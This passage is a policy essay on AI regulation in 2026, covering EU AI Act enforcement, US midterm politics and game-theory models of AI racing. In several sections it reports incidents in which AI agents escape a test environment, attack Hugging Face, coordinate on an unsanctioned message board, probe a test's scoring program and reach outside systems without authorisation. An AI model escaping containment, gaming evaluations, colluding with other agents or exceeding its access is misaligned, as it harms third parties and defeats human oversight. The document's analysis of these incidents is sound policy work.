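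Late technical standards contributed to a later delay. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and open to human oversight, but leaves the measurable detail to European standards bodies, which work by consensus and finished late. According to Legal 500, the Omnibus's preamble attributes the postponement to the late standards and to national governments that were slow to set up their supervisory authorities. Waiting for standards at least spares companies from guessing what the law requires, while a government's failure to appoint a regulator protects nobody. Fear of falling behind the United States and China also added pressure for a delay, and in July 2025 dozens of European chief executives asked for a two-year pause, so it is hard to say how much of the postponement the missing standards explain.

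The EU can move faster than this. The Omnibus went from proposal to law in about eight months, and in that time legislators added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The harm was specific and very visible, and almost nobody wanted to defend it. Pessimists could fairly reply that people had already been harmed by the time the law was passed.

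### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate them, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

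Their first hard case had already happened in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in the last week of August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that the Commission could recall a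 model in extreme cases. The Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

In early November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Faster lawmaking would not have solved this problem, because companies already had a duty to report incidents and the Commission had the power to enforce it, yet the Commission still lacked a full picture of what had happened.

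Some lawyers also dispute whether the Act applied, arguing that it covers models on the market and exempts those still in testing. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, answered that the rules apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

The European Commission sent companies its first questions within a month of gaining its powers. That is quick, but questions alone do not make a model safer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three campaign groups urged the EU in a November open letter to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. The groups also want the EU to verify what companies tell it, since the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

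### Amodei's case that policy is running late

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that governments are falling behind even as they become more willing to act. He expects the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if AI keeps improving at its recent rate for another year or two. The US Congress can take longer than that to pass a law.

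Amodei does not think legislators should have regulated everything sooner. Citing the Collingridge dilemma, he argues that a detailed law in 2023 or 2024 might have demanded pointless paperwork and missed the main risks. He says Anthropic has had this trouble with its own voluntary safety rules, and that low-value requirements could easily consume 95% of compliance effort. The company therefore backed laws that mostly required disclosure, including several in American states. He now considers the danger clear enough for binding rules, chiefly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much frontier models threaten cybersecurity. Under his proposal, which is modeled on aviation regulation, independent testers would examine the largest models for their ability to assist cyberattacks, help make biological weapons, escape human control or automate AI research, and the government could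 block the release of a model that failed.

He gives no method for his estimate that current measures are "at least a year out of step". Anthropic could also afford mandatory tests more easily than a small rival could. Still, the AI Act lends the estimate some support, because its duties on model providers began a year before the power to enforce them. At the recent rate, the time horizon would grow eightfold in that year.

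The Act gives less support to Amodei's view that detailed rules would have been premature in 2023. The Commission now relies on the duties to test models, secure them and report incidents, which negotiators agreed on in December of that year. Legislators foresaw the general danger, but not that it would first appear during testing before release, which they exempted. Amodei's proposal has a similar weakness. A power to block releases would not stop an agent from escaping while its developer is still testing it, though his proposed rules on security and prompt reporting might help.

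### The case that institutions have time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a calmer view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. They argue that adoption takes decades. Electric power stations existed for nearly 40 years before productivity rose much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and jobs. By August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

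They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly predicting sepsis that doctors had already spotted. Hospitals that have had this experience will be slower to buy similar tools.

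If AI's effects arrive this slowly, legislators can watch how people use it and regulate the uses that cause trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit damage and recover from it, to restrictions on who may build or obtain powerful models. They argue that restrictions would leave a few companies supplying everybody, so that one flaw could affect every product built on the same model, and that the restrictions would fail as soon as somebody leaked a restricted model or built one as capable. They accept that slow regulation is a problem even at today's rate of adoption, citing social media as an example. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, rejects their premise that advanced AI would spread slowly.

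So far, the economic evidence from 2026 favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), notes that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts their account of the economy, although he disagrees with them about safety. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

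Their argument about safety has held up much worse in 2026. Their original essay held that risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in methods was not directly relevant. But no customers were using the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The essay also assumed that a system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before being given access to important ones, but these agents reached other companies' computers without anyone's permission.

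In the follow-up, published before that attack, Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They argue that restrictions would still gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download trail the best ones by about that much, and that governments should spend the time protecting hospitals, schools and power grids. They point out that software companies dealt with the internet worms of earlier decades by improving their products and paying people who reported flaws, without anyone having to restrict access to computers. That is a fair account of what worked, but for a while teenagers could bring down major websites. Resilience also takes legislation, money and coordination between agencies, which Narayanan and Kapoor admit the US government is bad at, so their remedy needs competent institutions as much as Amodei's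 does.

The time institutions have to respond to a harm depends on how it spreads. Before a new AI system can unfairly reject job applicants, an employer must buy it and fit it into the company's hiring process, whereas a single attacker or escaped agent can do damage before a model has any customers. This suggests the EU was roughly right to postpone the high-risk duties and keep the date for frontier models, although older algorithms already make many of the decisions that the postponed rules would cover.

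### Laws that are easier to change

Legislators can also build some flexibility into a law. The AI Act delegates certain powers to the Commission, which can add uses to the high-risk list without a new law. Parliament or the governments can veto such a change, normally within three months. This weakens accountability, because officials make the choice and elected politicians have to notice it in time to object. The Act therefore lets the Commission add high-risk uses only within areas already on the list. It also doesn't let the Commission create new bans, which is why the ban on sexual images needed full legislation.

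The Commission can also update the threshold above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, set at 10^25 arithmetical operations in training. The Centre for Future Generations cites estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, while the computing power used in training grows four- or fivefold. After three years at those rates, a developer could match a model that once needed 10^25 operations with about 4 × 10^23, far below the threshold. The largest training runs would have grown 64 to 125 times, so the threshold would also catch many models that were no longer exceptional. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of what it can do. Each adjustment makes the law fit better, but it also makes it harder for a company planning a training run to know which duties it will face.

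Another option is to write a rule whose requirements change with the technology. Under the new ban on sexual images, a provider whose general-purpose tool could foreseeably produce them must have adequate safeguards, and William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that adequate means reflecting the state of the art. Legislators don't have to amend the law when better filters appear, but a company cannot be sure that last year's filter is still good enough, and regulators need enough expertise to judge. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start once standards were available, but legislators chose certainty over flexibility and set fixed dates in the final Omnibus.

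A sunset clause makes a law or a power expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. It suits rules written under great uncertainty, because their supporters must justify them again when more is known. But it also leaves companies unsure whether to invest in compliance and gives lobbyists a regular opportunity to end a useful rule. Legislators can also come to renew powers out of habit. The US Congress set many surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent and kept extending others until 2020. The AI Act has a mild version of a sunset clause, under which the Commission's delegated powers last five years but renew automatically unless Parliament or the governments object.

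## The 2026 US elections and the politics of AI rules

Slow procedures explain part of the EU's delay, but politicians also need a reason to act. If voters respond only to harm they can already see, a government may act late even when its procedures are quick. The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 offer a test of this. Voters chose the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors, after a year in which AI had become a campaign issue and people in the AI industry had paid for campaigns for and against strict rules.

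### Whether voters reward prevention

The best-known evidence of electoral short-termism is Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They compared county results in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparation in each county. The president's party gained votes where relief spending rose. Preparation spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented about $15 of later damage. The government spent roughly $3 billion a year on relief and $200 million on preparation in that period, as one would expect if politicians knew what voters reward.

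The $15 figure is less certain than the voting result, because officials chose which counties got the money and a few enormous disasters caused much of the damage. The voters may also have been less careless than they seem. Sean Gailmard and John Patty argue in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that someone who cannot tell whether a levee was needed may reasonably suspect a favour to a contractor, whereas the need for relief after a flood is obvious. AI rules invite the same suspicion, because voters cannot see an attack that a rule prevented and may wonder whether a company that supports strict rules wants safety or fewer competitors.

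Governments sometimes invest for the long term. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), Alan Jacobs compared pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. He found that politicians imposed costs early when they felt safe from defeat, believed the investment would pay off, and could overcome or compensate the groups that stood to lose. In 1997, for example, Canada's federal and provincial governments agreed to raise pension contributions from about 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% within six years, mostly to build a fund for later retirees. Jacobs and Scott Matthews later found in survey experiments that people discount distant benefits largely because they doubt the government will deliver them. If so, a credible plan could win more support than a vague promise.

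### Two campaigns funded by AI money

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in 2026. Leading the Future began in August 2025, and its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First started months later to oppose it. The figures below come from a post-election count in NDTV Profit (2026).

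| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter rules |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |
| Win rate | 85% | 59% |

Anthropic's role in election spending is less direct than some headlines suggested. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, while the company gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition has limited effect, because a gift that covers a group's policy work can free other donors' money for campaigning.

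Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it was more effective. A group that backed 38 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and 10 who each had a 50% chance should expect about 41 winners out of 48, even if its money changed nothing. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. It would be fairer to compare the results with forecasts made before the spending began, but this would also be difficult in a year when Democrats did unusually well almost everywhere.

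A donor can still have good reasons to support a safe candidate. The money may get the donor a hearing, and blocking or weakening a bill in Congress is easier than passing one. But winners do not always side with their backers. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and NDTV Profit reports that he then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

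The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. His loss doesn't show that industry money defeated him, because the side that wanted stricter rules spent nearly twice as much. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan notes, and voters had no strong anti-regulation candidate to choose.

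The race may have mattered more as a warning to other legislators, who had reason to be cautious after seeing $8 million spent against a colleague. But Bores's defeat also mobilised supporters of AI safety, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

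In South Carolina's Senate race, super PACs linked to Leading the Future backed the Republican, Darline Graham, with more than $4.1 million according to NDTV Profit, or $4.8 million according to Stan. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a heavily Republican state. The result shows that a few million dollars cannot reliably protect a candidate, but it doesn't show that AI caused Graham's defeat, because Republicans were losing for many other reasons.

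### What voters said about AI

Pollsters asked about AI in several ways during 2026, and the answers seem to conflict. Pew Research Center (*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026) and Napolitan News Service (2026) each surveyed registered voters. NBC News ran an October poll, which Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses, and an exit poll, which Nazzaro and Frazin cover in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

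| Poll | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Napolitan, May | Favour or oppose a new data centre in your community? | 49% favour, 40% oppose |
| Pew, autumn | How important is AI to your vote? | 44% "very important" |
| NBC, October | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% AI data centres |
| NBC exit poll | How much did data centres matter to your vote for Congress? | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |
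| NBC exit poll | Would you support or oppose a new data centre in your community? | 76% oppose |
| NBC exit poll | Will AI do society more harm or more good? | About two-thirds more harm |

The 56% and 3% figures are compatible because a voter can call data centres a major factor and still name inflation as the country's biggest problem. Naming data centres in a question also prompts people to care about them. Pew's list gives a better sense of how AI compares with other issues. It came eleventh of sixteen, far behind the economy at 84%.

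Opposition to local data centres rose during the year, from 49% to 61% by the summer, according to polling cited in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Wording also affects the result. When Napolitan asked voters to choose between a candidate who would ban new data centres because of their energy and water use and one who would build them for jobs and tax revenue, they split 41% to 42%. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, included intermediate options in its July *National Tracking Poll* (2026). In that poll, 14% thought communities should simply support construction, 29% wanted limits, and 42% wanted data centres to disclose their energy use and follow stronger local rules.

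When asked in August 2026 to explain their views on data centres in their own words, 28% of 1,000 adults mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a distrust of AI or its makers, and only 10% utility bills, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) found that expectations about quality of life shaped people's support more than any other factor. Reason argues instead that electricity prices are voters' main worry about data centres, and earlier elections give this explanation some support. In November 2025, Democrats unseated two Republicans on Georgia's utility commission after Georgia Power's bills rose six times in two years.

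Many Americans also worry about AI's effect on jobs. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites polls in which 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce employment. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports a survey on AI's effect on 13 areas of life. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by 46 percentage points on jobs, 50 on children's safety online and 63 on privacy. Medical research was the only area where optimists led.

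None of these questions covered catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a system that escapes human control. A voter who told NBC that AI would do more harm than good might have been thinking of extinction or of her daughter's phone use. In a 2025 YouGov survey, about four in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. But respondents gave up nothing by answering, so these surveys don't show what they would sacrifice for such rules or whether they would change their votes to get them.

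### State laws and federal preemption

State legislatures had tried to act on catastrophic risk well before the midterms. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill written by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and yearly outside audits. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused grave harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost when a smaller model used for a sensitive purpose might be more dangerous.

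Newsom's objection had some merit, because a model's size is a crude measure of its danger, as the EU has found with its own computing threshold. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which still applies only to the largest models. It requires their developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it drops the earlier bill's audits and shutdown requirement. In New York, too, the governor accepted disclosure rules after the legislature had voted for stronger ones. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

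Most other state laws deal with how people use AI. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* mentions disclosure requirements in Utah and rules on AI in employment in Illinois. In May 2026, Connecticut's legislature passed a bipartisan bill on AI in employment, consumer systems and services for young people.

Federal preemption means using a national law to override state laws on the same subject. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) sets out supporters' argument that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. A single standard would also spare small firms the cost of tracking every state's rules. Opponents have little objection to a strong national law, but they fear that Congress will cancel the state rules without comparable replacements. Much therefore depends on whether the federal rule is a ceiling, which forbids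 stricter state laws, or a floor, which overrides only weaker ones.

Supporters of preemption have struggled to achieve it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state laws and to consider withholding broadband money from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports objections from both parties, including from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who said such an order could not block states. The Justice Department set up a task force to sue states, but National Law Review describes several other parts of the plan as stalled.

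In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a more serious bargain in a 269-page draft bill. It would bar states from regulating how companies build AI for three years, but let them regulate its use. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and let independent auditors inspect them every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a foreseeable danger of death or serious injury to more than 50 people from a cyberattack or an AI system acting without meaningful oversight. The audit requirement and the limits on state regulation would expire together unless Congress renewed them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI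 draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI.

### Congress after the election

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. By 1 December Congress still had no general law on frontier models, and the White House was relying on a voluntary accord with six companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the preparations for the new Congress in January. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had written with Obernolte, so that it would override only weaker state laws. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed an AI safety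 caucus, which plans to help write bills and investigate incidents.

Winning a majority does not let Democrats pass these bills alone. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so they would have to win over at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or about 31 votes beyond their own in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats also disagree about procedure. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against one to protect their own authority.

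States face fewer of these obstacles. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and they won full control of six more state governments. If Congress remains deadlocked, companies may eventually accept stricter terms to get a federal law, since each new state law makes the patchwork they complain about more costly.

### Distortion, correction or visible costs

The evidence only partly supports the view that institutions distorted sound public values. The veto of SB 1047, the weakening of the RAISE Act and a Senate rule that lets a minority block a popular bill all support it, and Gallup's 80% suggests that most Americans want safety rules. But the public's wishes were broad and weakly held, and politicians can ignore a preference that rarely changes how people vote. Industry money also had less success than this view implies. It failed to save Graham, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against something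 the industry wanted very much.

Elections did put pressure on politicians over data centres, even before anyone voted. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centres. The campaign group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and officials then shut down the automatic system that was issuing them. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had called it a pause "in name only". On the same day, voters approved all but one or two of 41 ballot measures on data centres, most of them local restrictions.

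The national result is harder to attribute to AI. CBS News (2026) found that voters were largely judging Trump and the economy. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that four in ten of the about 80,000 people in the AP Voter Poll said they were voting to oppose him. The researchers in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centres leaned Democratic even after allowing for party, ideology and background, but a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the issue changed anyone's vote. Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who ran ads about data centres did worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republicans had adopted the same position. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre near them and still voted Republican. Because a vote for Congress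 covers every issue at once, it is a poor way to correct policy on any particular one.

The evidence best fits the view that voters responded to harms they could see. They acted decisively against data centres, which take up land and use water, but no comparable movement formed around testing frontier models. Even so, the vote was less short-sighted than the one Healy and Malhotra studied. Many towns acted preventively, restricting data centres before anyone had built one there, and people could judge the harm by looking at a neighbouring county. Some voters were also objecting to AI itself, and data centres were something their towns could vote on. CBS found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good were the ones who opposed data centres.

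However, local bans are a poor substitute for rules on the models. A developer refused in one county can build in another, and a ban would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Voters also cannot safely wait until a frontier system does harm in their community and then respond at the next election, because companies may already be running far more capable systems by then.

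## AI companies' attempts to slow down in 2026

Frontier AI companies can slow down without a law requiring it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so briefly in 2026. Many people in the industry doubt that this can last. They argue that a company that stops to fix a problem loses its lead to a less careful rival, so even executives who fear the technology have to keep going. Whether they are right depends on what each company stands to gain or lose. Economists study these incentives with simple models called games.

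### The race argument

Suppose two companies each choose between caution and racing, and higher numbers are better for the company that gets them.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each company gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

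A penalty can solve this problem. If a regulator takes 2 points from any company that races, a company that races alone gets 2 points, and two companies that both race get 0 each. Each company then scores higher by being cautious, whatever its rival does. The expected penalty must exceed 1 point, so a regulator who can take only 2 points must catch more than half of the companies that race. Without inspections, the rule would leave the original game unchanged.

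The game also changes if racing endangers the racer. Suppose this danger cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5. Each company now prefers caution if the other is cautious (3 against 2.5), but still prefers to race if the other races (2 against 1). This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan. Each company's choice now depends on how much it trusts the other. If A thinks B will be cautious with probability q, caution is worth 3q + (1 − q) to A and racing is worth 2.5q + 2(1 − q), so A should hold back if q is above two-thirds. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same reasoning to countries and argues that inspections only have to make each side confident enough, not certain.

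The game-theory model that best fits AI competition depends on how much the players fear the technology itself. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma between countries by assuming that a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. Under that assumption, a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But the formula leaves out the chance that a country's own system escapes control, which is the main reason anyone would pause.

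*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* accounts for the probability, p, that the winner's AI causes a disaster. W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a disaster. If nobody builds the AI, everyone gets zero. A lone builder expects (1 − p)W − pD, which is less than zero when p is above W/(W + D), and the race then becomes a stag hunt. That threshold is 50% if a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. According to the post, both Amodei and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, have given probabilities of at least 10%. One reader replied that an executive who expects superhuman AI to cure ageing may see never building it as a death sentence, so zero would be the wrong value for the outcome where everyone stops.

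*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI between any number of teams. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle on safety levels at which no team would gain by changing only its own.

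If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, that safety level is μ/(en), capped at 1. Here μ is the highest possible capability, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 1, which means a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as it would from the largest possible difference in capability.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
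|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely in these examples. Knowledge also increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead. However, this knowledge is only about capability. Armstrong and his co-authors did not include outsiders who check each team's precautions, or penalties for dropping them. They also assumed that the race ends when one team wins, whereas real companies release model after model and can respond to what their rivals do.

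Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that AI is an arms race. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she urged people who fear dangerous AI to consider slowing its development as well as trying to build a safe version first. In TIME in 2023, she argued that, unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner may be the AI itself. She compared the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them thinks he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway, but his own sprint could drown everybody.

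In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that the fact that people are racing doesn't show that racing is in their interest. She gives the example of several cities hauling wooden horses through their gates as fast as possible, each afraid that its enemies will get theirs in first, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. She objects to the word "race" because people use it to excuse risks to others and to give up on coordination before trying it.

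Grace's argument works better for countries than for companies. She acknowledges that researchers and investors may care a lot whether Meta beats Microsoft, even if most people don't. A company that falls behind loses customers within months, while a disaster is uncertain and would mostly harm people outside the company. AI development could therefore be a stag hunt for governments but a prisoner's dilemma for the companies they regulate.

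### From a dropped pledge to the first pauses

Anthropic's change to its safety policy shows how much influence the race argument has. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. This commitment did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026. Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic was no longer willing to risk getting the 1 in the first table.

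In June, Anthropic called for a way for leading developers and governments to slow or pause AI development together, according to Quartz (2026). In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter about the pace of AI development. The incident that changed the debate also happened that month.

OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with their usual safeguards switched off because it expected them to stay inside an isolated test environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models used a software flaw to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents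 were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

OpenAI responded in August by pausing some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports the pause lasted two weeks and covered the training that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release.

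In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the whole industry: AI was speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a fanatical collective. The agents did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

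His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, as banks do with some of their supervisors. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

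*Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, and that Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then usually take more interest in those practices. The two-company game leaves out this incentive. But the incentive works best for a company in the lead, and Amodei admits that by staying in the lead, Anthropic pushes its rivals to go faster.

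OpenAI had to stop again about a week after the essay, when an agent in training that should have been offline exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. During the pause, it used other agents to attack its own systems, and they found flaws in almost every service that allowed some internet access. It then resumed training without any internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

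The September pause shows that a company can stop its most important work at short notice, even with strong competitors. The pause also had a clear end, since OpenAI could resume once it had fixed the faults it found. Deciding when to end a pause is harder if nobody knows how to fix the problem, such as agents that ignore the limits people set.

On 29 September, during OpenAI's pause, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalty for breaking these shared commitments, so it would not change a company's choice in a prisoner's dilemma. It could still help in a stag hunt if the auditors' findings made the companies trust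 one another more.

### The statements of 30 November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies would have to assess risks.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit their models.
3. Evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The government could block training or deployment above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

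UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that companies would have to assess risks before training a model, before using it internally, and before selling it. These assessments would also cover models still in testing, which Amodei's June proposal largely missed.

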